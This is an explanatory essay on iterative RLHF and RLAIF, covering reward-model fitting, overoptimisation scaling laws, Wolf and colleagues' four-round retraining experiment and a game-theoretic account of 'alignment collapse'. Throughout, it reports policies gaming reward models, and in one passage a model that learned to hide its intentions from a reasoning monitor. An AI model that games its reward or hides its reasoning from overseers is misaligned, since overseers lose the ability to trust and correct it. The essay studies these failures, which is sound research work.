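# Retraining reward models on a policy's own outputs: correction or shared drift in iterative RLHF and RLAIF

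## How the loop works and the two outcomes in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its responses. People compare pairs of responses and say which one is better. Engineers fit a second model to those comparisons so that it can score any response, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They use the second model because training needs scores for hundreds of thousands of responses, and paying people to read them all would cost too much. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes the comparisons, and the rest is the same.

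The language model in training is the *policy*, which gives a probability to every possible response. The *judge* scores the policy's responses, and a judge that learned to score from comparisons is a *reward model*. The *labeller* is the person or AI system that makes the comparisons. Many developers repeat the training in *rounds*. In each round, they draw new responses from the latest policy, have labellers compare them, retrain the judge on those comparisons and train the policy again. Researchers disagree about whether to expect repeated rounds to bring the judge closer to what people want or to let the judge and policy drift together towards behaviour nobody asked for. Either may happen.

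Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the loop to train simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. While the agent acted, people compared clips of its behavior and the software refitted a reward model to all the comparisons so far. The team taught a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons. The AI company Anthropic later applied repeated rounds of this process to a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Later that year Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human harmfulness labels with labels from a language model and named the result RLAIF.

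Suppose a developer writes down the principle "acknowledge uncertainty", meaning that the model should say when it doesn't know. In the first batch of responses, most hedged answers are to questions where there is real doubt, so labellers favour those answers. A judge can reproduce the labels fairly well by checking for phrases such as "may", "it is possible that" and "I'm not certain". Going by what it rewards, its *reading* of the principle is "contains hedging phrases".

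### From comparisons to a score

Engineers usually fit the judge with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired contests into ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a hidden strength $p$, a positive number, and that item A beats item B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, and the probability that a labeller picks A becomes

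$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the judge gives the hedged answer 2 points and the plain answer 1, the formula predicts that labellers will pick the hedged one about 73% of the time. The prediction rises to 88% for a gap of 2 points and 95% for a gap of 3. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

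Engineers build the judge by giving a language model a small output layer that produces a single number per response. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the labeller's choice. In the case above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the hedged answer and 1.31 if they picked the plain one. Training adjusts the judge's weights to reduce the total loss over tens of thousands of comparisons.

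The loss does not include the labeller's reasons. If every hedged answer in the training data comes from a question with real doubt, a reward model that looks for the word "may" does as well as one that checks whether the doubt is real. Their losses differ only if the data include a needlessly hedged answer that a labeller has marked down.

### Training the policy on the score

Engineers then train the policy by reinforcement learning. It produces responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Most recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood at the start. The quantity to maximise is

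$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $y$ a response and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two match.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the best policy under this objective: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model hedges 10% of the time on a question whose answer is not in doubt, and the judge wrongly scores the hedged answer 2 points above the plain one. With $\lambda=1$, the trained policy hedges 45% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.41 nats. With $\lambda=0.5$,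 it hedges 86% of the time, at 1.58 nats.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the change is an improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, notes that KL divergence combines all kinds of change into one number, so a policy can adopt a flattering tone while incurring very little penalty. Developers have also set the penalty's coefficient very low, as in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where it was 0.001. The divergence there usually stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty usually took less than a tenth of a point off the reward, and according to the paper it may have been unnecessary.

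### Why a frozen judge fails

A judge learns from the responses that existed when the labellers did their work. Training then moves the policy towards the responses that score highest, which are the ones the judge has the least data on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model's outputs mostly deserve low scores, so a judge that learned from them is unreliable on responses that deserve high scores. A *blind spot* is a kind of response that the judge scores wrongly because its training data had too few examples.

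Christiano and colleagues saw this in 2017 when they ran a version of their system in which people compared clips only at the beginning of training. On Pong, the frozen reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not just at the beginning.

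Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put numbers on the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the job, so they let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. Such a stand-in is a *gold judge*. They trained smaller judges on its labels, trained policies against the smaller judges, and kept checking what the gold judge made of the results. The smaller judge's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

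$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

with $\alpha$ capturing the early gains and $\beta$ the later damage. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Training past that peak, where a higher judge score no longer means a better response, is *overoptimisation*. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so their peak came later, but it still came. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

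These were GPT-3-era models, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as its closest precedent.

Anthropic found a milder version of the same effect with real human labels. It split its comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. This probably understates the problem, because both models were trained on labels from the same group of people and could share errors, as the paper acknowledges.

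### One round, step by step

If the trouble is that the policy has left the judge's training data behind, the obvious remedy is to collect data where the policy is now. In Anthropic's 2022 version a round went like this:

1. Anthropic put its best current policies behind a chat window. Crowdworkers typed whatever they liked and got two responses each time. These are *fresh samples*, responses from the current policy and not from an earlier one.
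2. The worker picked the more helpful and honest response. Anthropic kept the comparison if the worker had more than the weakest preference.
3. Anthropic mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new judges on the lot.
4. It trained new policies against the new judges, and these went behind the chat window for the next round.

This ran roughly weekly for about five weeks and yielded 22,000 comparisons, on top of 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from earlier models. One worry was that RLHF narrows the range of a policy's outputs, which would make the fresh samples too similar to improve the judge much. Anthropic partly addressed this by giving workers several versions of the policy at once. The task also got harder as the policies improved. The final judge matched workers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the earliest model and 67% of those from the newest models. Telling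 a good answer from a slightly better one is difficult for a judge, and presumably for a crowdworker too.

Using AI labels changes only the second step. Bai and colleagues showed a language model a conversation, two candidate responses and a written principle, and asked which response was better by that principle. They wrote sixteen principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the better response was the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label was the pair of probabilities that the model assigned to the options "A" and "B", such as 80 and 20 percent, so it could show how strongly the model preferred a response, whereas a crowdworker's click shows only which one they chose. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. The 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness still came from people.

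Bai and colleagues labelled and trained in a single pass, but they gave faster iteration as one of their motives, since a developer who changes the objective no longer has to hire people to label everything again. A less visible drawback is that the AI labeller applies its own understanding of "harmful" to each pair instead of a human's. Bai and colleagues describe the judge as a distillation of "LM interpretations of a set of principles". If the labelling model interprets "acknowledge uncertainty" as using hedging phrases, the judge will learn that reading even if the labels are perfectly consistent. Some later systems go further and have the policy label its own responses.

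### Repair or collapse

The argument for retraining is that a reward model is unreliable where it lacks data, and optimizing a policy for high scores produces exactly the responses the reward model lacks data on. Labelling those responses fills the gap. In 2022, Anthropic hypothesized that data from the upper end of the score range should make the next reward model more reliable there, which allows a better policy, which supplies better data.

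Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply. Take a training run that covers a distance $d$ and cut it into $k$ rounds, each with a new judge and each covering $d/k$. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k),$$

so the rounds are worth an extra $\beta d\log k$. Four rounds add about $1.39\,\beta d$ and sixteen add twice that. The gain applies only to the damage that comes from leaving the judge's training data. Plain noise in the scores, which sits in the $\alpha$ term, is as bad as before. The authors presented all this as a calculation under simplifying assumptions, and they expected it to break down when the rounds get too short. It also takes for granted a gold judge that stays put while everything else moves.

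By 2024, practitioners widely accepted the repair view. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes iterative RLHF as "widely reported to outperform its offline counterpart by a large margin". Controlled experiments also support this view, though the gains are smaller in later rounds.

Wang and colleagues accept most of this. They study reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without doing what its designers wanted, and they list updating the judge and policy together as a remedy for the frozen-judge problem. But they warn that if the two adapt too closely to each other "without external grounding", the loop can collapse into shared shortcuts. They reason that a score compresses many human concerns into one number, so quite different responses get the same score, and training pushes the policy towards whichever of those responses is easiest to produce. Retraining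 the judge on the policy's output may then make the shortcut permanent, because that output now reflects the shortcut.

That mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that Wang and colleagues cite for it is weaker than their wording suggests. Their introduction says that judges and policies "often" converge on shared blind spots, and cites two studies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation tends to fall over successive rounds, though some of its runs failed to recover from a bad start. The other study concerns a monitor that read a model's reasoning during coding tasks. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the model learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. This shows a policy adapting to a monitor, but Wang and colleagues describe no later step in which anyone retrained the monitor on the policy's new outputs. *Optimizing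 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which builds on the survey's framework, distinguishes a policy that adapts to a fixed evaluator from a cycle in which people repair the evaluator and the policy responds to the repair. It also points out that compressing an objective into a score does not prove that hacking must follow.

So the warning is best treated as a hypothesis about a certain kind of loop. The repair argument is also conditional, because it requires a labeller who recognises a bad response on seeing it. Much of the disagreement is therefore a factual question about whether labellers mark down new exploits when the policy produces them.

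### The judge's score, the labeller's verdict and the outside verdict

Answering that question takes three separate measurements. The *judge's score* is the number the policy trains on. The *labeller's verdict* is the labeller's choice between two responses, and these choices make up the judge's next training set. The *outside verdict* is the choice made by people whose labels never train the judge and who go by what the writers of the instruction meant.

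Anthropic's data suggest that even human labels can differ from what people actually intend. On about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The crowdworkers were told that lying isn't helpful, but they still often chose responses with web links that didn't work. More comparisons from the same workers would train the reward model to reward dead links more reliably. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and intent as the main thing their experiment leaves out.

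A change of instructions can open the same gap. Bai and colleagues believe that Anthropic's earlier harmlessness labels favoured evasive answers, and that reward models trained on those labels therefore rewarded evasion. In their own tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under that instruction, the harmlessness scores of the policy trained with the older method fell in the later stages of its training. Outside evaluations therefore depend on the instructions evaluators receive, and comparing results across rounds requires keeping those instructions the same.

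*Correction* means that the judge's score moves closer to the outside verdict each round. *Shared drift* means that the judge's score and the labeller's verdict agree, but both diverge from the outside verdict.

In the hedging judge example, the policy has had one round of training and answers a question about the boiling point of water at sea level with "It may be around 100 °C, though I can't be certain." The first judge gives this a high score because its training data never contained a needless hedge. In the next round, the fresh samples include both this answer and a plain "100 °C", and a labeller has to choose between them. A careful labeller who knows the fact picks the plain answer, and the new judge learns to give lower scores to hedging on settled facts. A hurried labeller may find the hedged answer more thoughtful. An AI labeller given the principle may check only for a hedging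 phrase.

| | Judge gives more points to | Labeller picks | People outside pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | hedged answer | no such pair yet | plain answer |
| After correction | plain answer | plain answer | plain answer |
| After shared drift | hedged answer | hedged answer | plain answer |

Real judges have erred on both sides of this principle. The worst mistake that Anthropic reported for its 2022 judge was a strong preference for a fluent, subtly false account of US presidential elections over a response that admitted not knowing. In *Constitutional AI*, overtrained policies put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers to hostile prompts. The sixteen principles included a reasonable request for politeness and care, and these phrases had become an easy way to meet it.

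In the last two rows of the table, the judge and labeller agree perfectly. The usual test, checking the retrained judge against held-out labels from the same labeller, therefore gives the same excellent accuracy in both cases.

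## What retraining on fresh samples repairs

One way to test the repair argument is to keep the same labeller, with the same standard, in every round. Any blind spot that survives is then one that fresh samples failed to fix. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran this test for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a gold judge as the labeller. Retraining brought the trained judge closer to the gold judge, but how much it helped depended on what they carried over from earlier rounds, and the gains shrank after the third round.

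### The experiment

The policy was a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Wolf and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example answers to produce a *starting policy* that some runs return to in every round. The trained judges had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a second set of runs. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of 52,000 instructions for research using simulated human feedback.

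The gold judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of the smaller judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) had already used it to study a single round of training in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The difference in size is deliberate. They explain that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, so the simulated labeller should be too complex for the smaller judges to copy perfectly.

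In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge picked the better one in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a new judge on these picks, always starting from the same pretrained checkpoint. They then trained the policy against the new judge for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every 300 steps, they had both judges score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and each seed took about 35 hours on one GPU.

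The KL penalty was also weak. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a policy that had moved 200 nats from its reference model lost only 0.02 points. Almost nothing else stopped the policy from exploiting any flaw in the judge.

### Four rounds of repair

The best results came from keeping every past comparison and restarting from the initial policy each round. With these settings, the average scores from the trained judge and the gold judge moved closer together over the rounds, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. Anthropic's 2022 assistant used the same combination.

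The improvement was most obvious late in training. In round one, the gold score fell steeply and went negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting policy. Responses were at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so at that distance the policy gave each token it wrote, on average, more than twice the probability the starting policy would have given it. By round four, policies restarted from the starting policy kept positive gold scores at that distance. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the sign means little by itself. The important change is that the score no longer collapsed in later rounds.

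Few developers would train past 200 nats on purpose, so results in that region are best seen as a stress test. Anthropic's runs usually stayed under 100 nats, though distances aren't strictly comparable between models of different sizes and response lengths.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. The gains may have shrunk because repair was working, since each round leaves fewer blind spots to find. They may also have shrunk because the 70-million-parameter judge had no capacity left to learn what the gold judge rewards. The 160-million-parameter judges consistently led to better gold scores, so limited capacity was probably part of the cause.

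More rounds might not produce a final, stable reward model either. An appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* points out that a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy, which then generates different data for training the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study that influence directly in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*.

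### Which comparisons to keep

By round four, there were 4,000 comparisons, 1,000 from each round. Wolf and colleagues tried training the judge on all of them, on the newest 1,000 alone, and on 1,000 sampled equally from the four rounds. In the runs below, they always went back to the starting policy and trained it against the newest judge.

| Judge | Comparisons | Who wrote the responses | Gold score of the policy it trained |
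|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1,000 | starting policy | negative beyond about 200 nats |
| Round four, newest data | 1,000 | round-three policy | stayed positive |
| Round four, equal sample | 1,000 | starting policy and the three trained policies | stayed positive, slightly better than newest data |
| Round four, all data | 4,000 | starting policy and the three trained policies | best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

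The advantage of keeping all the data, shown in the last row, probably comes mostly from quantity rather than from training on old mistakes. The all-data judge had four times as many comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimisation. The equal sample is a fairer test of whether older data helps because it keeps the amount of data constant, and it beat the newest data only slightly. Wolf and colleagues also describe the result as a benefit of scaling up the reward model's training data.

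The cleanest evidence for fresh samples is in the first two rows. Both judges started from the same checkpoint and learned from 1,000 comparisons, and the policies they trained also shared a starting point. The main difference is the source of the responses in those comparisons. The judge trained on the round-three policy's output succeeded where the round-one judge failed, as the repair argument predicts. Unfortunately, this is the one configuration that Wolf and colleagues ran with four seeds instead of eight, because they were short of computing power.

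The paper doesn't include a judge trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses, with no fresh samples. That judge's results would have shown how much of the all-data judge's lead came from retraining and how much from having more labels.

Besides adding data, old comparisons can preserve evidence about flaws that training has made rare. Suppose the starting policy breaks off mid-sentence in 10% of its responses. Among 1,000 pairs, about 180 will contain one finished and one unfinished response, which gives the first judge plenty of evidence that unfinished responses are worse. If training then cuts the problem to 0.1% of responses, only about two of the next 1,000 pairs will contain one of each. A new judge trained only on those pairs has almost no evidence about unfinished responses, and if the policy is reset to its starting point, 10% of its responses will be unfinished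 again. Training the new judge on the old comparisons as well gives it the 180 useful pairs.

The same reasoning may explain why the all-data judge had its clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats. The fresh samples for each round come from the end of the previous round's training, when the policy has already moved a long way, but a policy that restarts has to pass through everything before that point. Nobody tested this explanation, and the larger dataset alone could account for the lead.

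Keeping all the data makes the judge's training time grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so Wolf and colleagues looked for a faster way to get the same benefit. They tried making each instruction appear exactly once in the equal sample, which helped a little between 100 and 250 nats and otherwise made only a modest difference.

### Keeping the old judges instead

Each round also produces a trained judge, so a developer could discard the old comparisons and combine the old judges with the new one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the judges' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the judges' weights into a single network. With the 70-million-parameter judges, averaging the scores or the weights worked about as well as using the newest judge alone, and neither matched a single judge trained on all the data.

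This seems at odds with Coste and colleagues' earlier report that a conservative ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance, but they studied only one round. In the iterated experiment, each reward model was trained on a different policy's responses, so the reward models are out of date to different degrees.

Averaging a new reward model with out-of-date ones might preserve an error that the new one has corrected. Suppose every reward model scores the plain answer "100 °C" at 0. The round-one model scores the needlessly hedged answer at 2, and the round-two model, trained on data in which that answer was marked down, scores it at −1. The mean is 0.5, so the policy still gains by hedging. Taking the lowest score instead gives −1 and removes the error. But if any one reward model mistakenly gives a good answer a low score, that score overrides all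 the others.

With larger judges of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by round four both came close to the all-data judge. Combining judges may therefore be a reasonable substitute for keeping data when the judges are good enough. Combining their scores requires the developer to run every judge on every response during training, but averaging their weights avoids this.

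### Where the policy starts each round

Continuing from the latest policy went badly in this experiment. The alternative, going back to the starting policy each round, seems wasteful because it discards everything the policy learned in the previous round. It also limits how far the policy can get, since all its progress has to come from one round of training.

Wolf and colleagues compared the two approaches using equally sampled data. Policies that restarted from the initial policy improved in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised in rounds one and two and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. So the finding that gold scores in later rounds stay positive beyond 200 nats holds for policies that restarted, but not for those that continued.

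Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that a policy's responses become less varied as it trains. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy produces, so a repaired judge isn't enough if the policy has stopped producing the better answer. Suppose round one leaves the policy hedging 99.9% of the time on settled facts, and the new judge correctly gives the plain answer a higher score. PPO collected 256 responses at a time in this experiment. Even if all 256 answered questions of this kind, fewer than one batch in four would contain even one plain answer to reward. If the starting policy hedges 10% of the time, about 230 of its 256 answers would be plain, and training could correct the rest quickly.

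The same lack of variety also limits the judge. When nearly every pair consists of two hedged answers, even a very good judge has few chances to mark a plain answer as better.

A compromise is to start each round from a blend of the two policies' weights:

$$\text{next start}=(1-\eta)\times\text{previous start}+\eta\times\text{trained policy}.$$

With $\eta=1$ the policy carries on unchanged, and with $\eta=0$ it returns to where the previous round began. This blending steadily improved the average gold score, but it did not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most, and it did not match full restarts within four rounds. It did better with the larger judge. Wolf and colleagues think blending might match or beat restarts after more rounds, which they did not run. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, alternatives to restarting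 "struggle to recover", which is slightly milder than the preprint's "often fail to recover".

These results complicate Gao and colleagues' estimate of what a developer gains by splitting a training run into rounds. They assume that each round starts where the last one stopped and that the policy still responds to training as well as it did at the beginning. Here, a policy that had become too uniform responded less well to further training.

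But the two cases differ in timing. Gao and colleagues divided a single run into rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran all 6,000 steps in every round, so their first policy was already badly overoptimised when it generated the next batch of responses. Wolf and colleagues conclude that stopping early matters if the policy isn't restarted. Shorter rounds might also prevent overoptimisation in a continued policy, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

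### Mismatches that averages hide

Average scores can make a judge look better than it is. A few greatly overrated responses barely change the average, but they can do a lot of damage because training pushes the policy towards the responses with the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of the trained judge's scores with the gold judge's.

They first rescaled each judge's scores to have mean zero and variance one, because shifting a judge's scores or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which policy it ranks higher. Then they computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If $a$ and $a'$ are two of the trained judge's scores, and $b$ and $b'$ are two of the gold judge's, then

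$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

The function $k$ measures how close two scores are. It equals one when they are the same and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. The first two terms measure how tightly each judge's scores cluster, and the last measures how close one judge's scores are to the other's. If the two judges' score distributions match, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

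For example, suppose the gold judge scores half of the responses +1 and the other half −1, while the trained judge scores nine in ten of them −1/3 and the remaining tenth +3. Both sets of scores have mean zero and variance one, so comparing means and variances doesn't reveal the difference. With $k(u,v)=e^{-(u-v)^2/2}$, the squared discrepancy is about 0.28. The mismatch matters because training will push the policy toward the responses that scored +3, and the gold judge scores no response above +1.

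In each of the experiment's four rounds, the discrepancy fell early, as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the judge's training data, then rose as the policy moved further away from them. This happened fastest in the first round. Even in later rounds, when the two judges' average scores were close, their score distributions diverged as training went on, so the gap in averages understates the remaining discrepancy.

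A low discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean that the judges agree, however, because the measure compares two collections of scores without matching them by response. Suppose half the answers are plain and half are needlessly hedged. If the gold judge gives +1 to the plain ones and −1 to the hedged ones, and the trained judge does the reverse, the discrepancy is zero. A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee the best policy either. In round four, judges trained on the newest data alone had a consistently low discrepancy, yet their policies earned lower gold scores than those of the all-data judges.

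### A labeller that never changes

The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and 1,000 comparisons per round is less than a quarter of what Anthropic's crowdworkers averaged per week in 2022. But size may matter less than expected, since Gao and colleagues found that the overoptimisation curve had the same shape for a larger policy. It seems reasonable to expect the same kind of repair in larger systems, though not the same numbers.

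The choice of labeller limits the result much more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the same gold judge labels every comparison and grades the final policies, so the labeller's verdict and the outside verdict can never disagree. Shared drift therefore can't happen, whatever the policy does. The experiment can detect a trained judge's failure to learn the standard but not a change in the standard itself.

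It also cannot detect a standard that was wrong from the beginning. Suppose the gold judge overrates long answers, a common fault in reward models, as Wolf and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Each round, the policy writes longer answers and the gold judge picks them. The trained judge learns to reward length, the gap between the two judges narrows, and the gold score rises. On a chart, this would look just like successful repair. Only people who didn't share the gold judge's bias toward long answers could tell the difference, and the experiment included no such people.

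A gold judge is also an unusually easy labeller to learn from. Its weights are fixed, so it gives a response the same score in round four as in round one, no matter how many similar responses it has scored in between. It also uses a single scale of quality, which a reward model can represent, whereas people disagree with one another, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers often did. The success of fresh samples in this setting therefore shows only that the repair argument works when the labeller reliably marks down bad responses, which is the argument's main assumption and is true here by design.

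At best, retraining in this setting would make the trained judge match the gold judge on every response. The policy would then in effect be training against the gold judge, which is also a frozen reward model, with 7 billion parameters and whatever flaws its own training left. The policy could begin to exploit those flaws, and this would appear as improvement on every score in the experiment.

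## How a policy shapes its future judge

A policy can distort its next judge even when every label is correct, because the judge learns only from the policy's responses. Gauthier and colleagues argue that ordinary training ignores this influence, so a policy can keep exploiting the judge's errors round after round, which they call *alignment collapse*. Their mathematics describes a real problem for judges that are too simple for their task. The evidence that it happens in language models is much weaker, and their proposed fix works only if the labeller is right.

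### The leader and the follower

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and can take into account how the other will react. In RLHF the policy leads, since its responses become the judge's training data, and the judge follows by fitting that data. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes the same arrangement in STA-RLHF, a training method from 2024. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by contrast, both players are policies, and the follower sees the leader's response before writing its own.

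Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi$ the judge's. $J(\theta,\phi)$ is what the policy maximises, the average judge score minus the KL penalty. $L(\theta,\phi)$ is the judge's average loss on that policy's responses. The leader's problem is

$$\max_\theta F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi).$$

$F$ measures how well a policy scores after the judge has retrained on that policy's responses. Ordinary training maximises $J$ with the judge fixed at its current weights.

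An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 40% of questions involve real doubt and the rest don't. A hedged answer is worth +1 where there is doubt and −1 where there isn't, and a plain answer is always worth 0. The labeller reports these values exactly. The judge is too simple to tell the two kinds of question apart, so it gives every plain answer 0 and every hedged answer the same score $w$, the average label of the hedged answers in its data.

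| Policy hedges on | True average value | Average score from a judge with $w=1$ | $w$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| doubtful questions only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| every question | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| no questions | 0 | 0 | no hedged answers to learn from |

The policy starts by hedging only where there is doubt, so fitting the judge gives $w=1$. Ordinary training then raises the average score from 0.4 to 1 by making the policy hedge on everything. The labeller marks down the needless hedges, refitting the judge lowers $w$ to −0.2, and the next round of training stops the policy from hedging at all. If a few stray hedges remain, spread evenly over all the questions, their average label is again −0.2, so $w$ stays the same. The loop therefore ends with a policy of value 0, even though a policy of value 0.4 was available and every label was correct.

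Evaluating each policy by its score after the judge is retrained would have avoided this. A policy that hedges on everything then scores −0.2, while the original policy still scores 0.4.

### The steering term

The chain rule splits the slope of $F$ into two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The first part is the usual policy gradient, the only part that standard algorithms such as PPO compute. The second part, the *steering term*, is the policy's effect on the retrained judge's weights multiplied by the effect of those weights on the policy's score.

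To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that a fully retrained judge sits at the bottom of its loss, where the slope in $\phi$ is zero. When the policy changes, the bottom moves, and the judge's weights must move with it to keep the slope at zero. This gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta},\qquad H=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi^2}.$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. The flatter the loss is there, the further a small change in the data can move the judge's weights.

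Gauthier and colleagues then rewrite this in terms of single responses, using a tool from statistics called the *influence function*. It gives the rate at which a model's fitted weights move as one training example gains extra weight in the data:

$$I(y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(y;\phi^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the judge's loss on response $y$. The steering term turns out to have the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, so it can be folded into the reward. Maximising $F$ amounts to training the policy on an *effective reward*,

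$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)+\bar g\cdot I(y),\qquad \bar g=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,[\nabla_\phi r(y')].$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of change in the judge's weights that would raise the policy's average score. A response gets a bonus if training on it moves the judge's weights in that direction and a penalty if it moves them the other way.

In the hedging example, the judge has one weight, $w$. If the policy hedges on a share $p$ of questions, then $H$ and $\bar g$ both equal $p$, and a hedged answer with label $U$ has influence $(U-w)/p$. The bonus is therefore $U-w$, and the effective reward is $w+(U-w)=U$. A needless hedge that the judge scores at +1 has an effective reward of −1, its true value.

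Something similar holds more widely. If a judge minimises squared error and can freely shift all its scores by a constant, retraining makes its average score on the policy's responses equal to their average label. Then

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[U(y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Training on the full gradient is then the same as training on the labeller's own values, even if the judge is too simple to reproduce them. Gauthier and colleagues don't give this argument, but it explains why adding the steering term should help when labels are correct. When labels are wrong, the policy ends up maximising the labeller's values, including the errors.

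### Why correct labels may not be enough

An appendix to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* splits the judge's score into the true value plus an error. Training on the score raises both, since the algorithm can't separate them. The policy moves towards responses that the judge overrates, the labeller gives them lower scores, and retraining corrects the judge. But by then the policy has moved, and further training can lead it to a new error.

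The main text makes the stronger claim that retraining on exploitative data "reinforces the very errors being exploited". This seems unlikely if the labels are correct, because training on an overrated response would then normally lower its score. The appendix's account of a judge that is always one step behind is more convincing.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that an error can last forever in one special case. In this case, a response is a list of numbers, the judge scores it with a weighted sum of them, and a penalty on the response's size replaces the KL penalty. The highest-scoring response then points in the same direction as the judge's weights. The judge trains only on that response, so training can make its weights larger or smaller but can't change their direction. If the weights point slightly the wrong way at the start, correct labels can't fix them, because the policy never produces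 a response in any other direction.

A simulated version of this game had 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true value. The ordinary policy increasingly used the other 47 and earned high scores from the judge while the true value fell.

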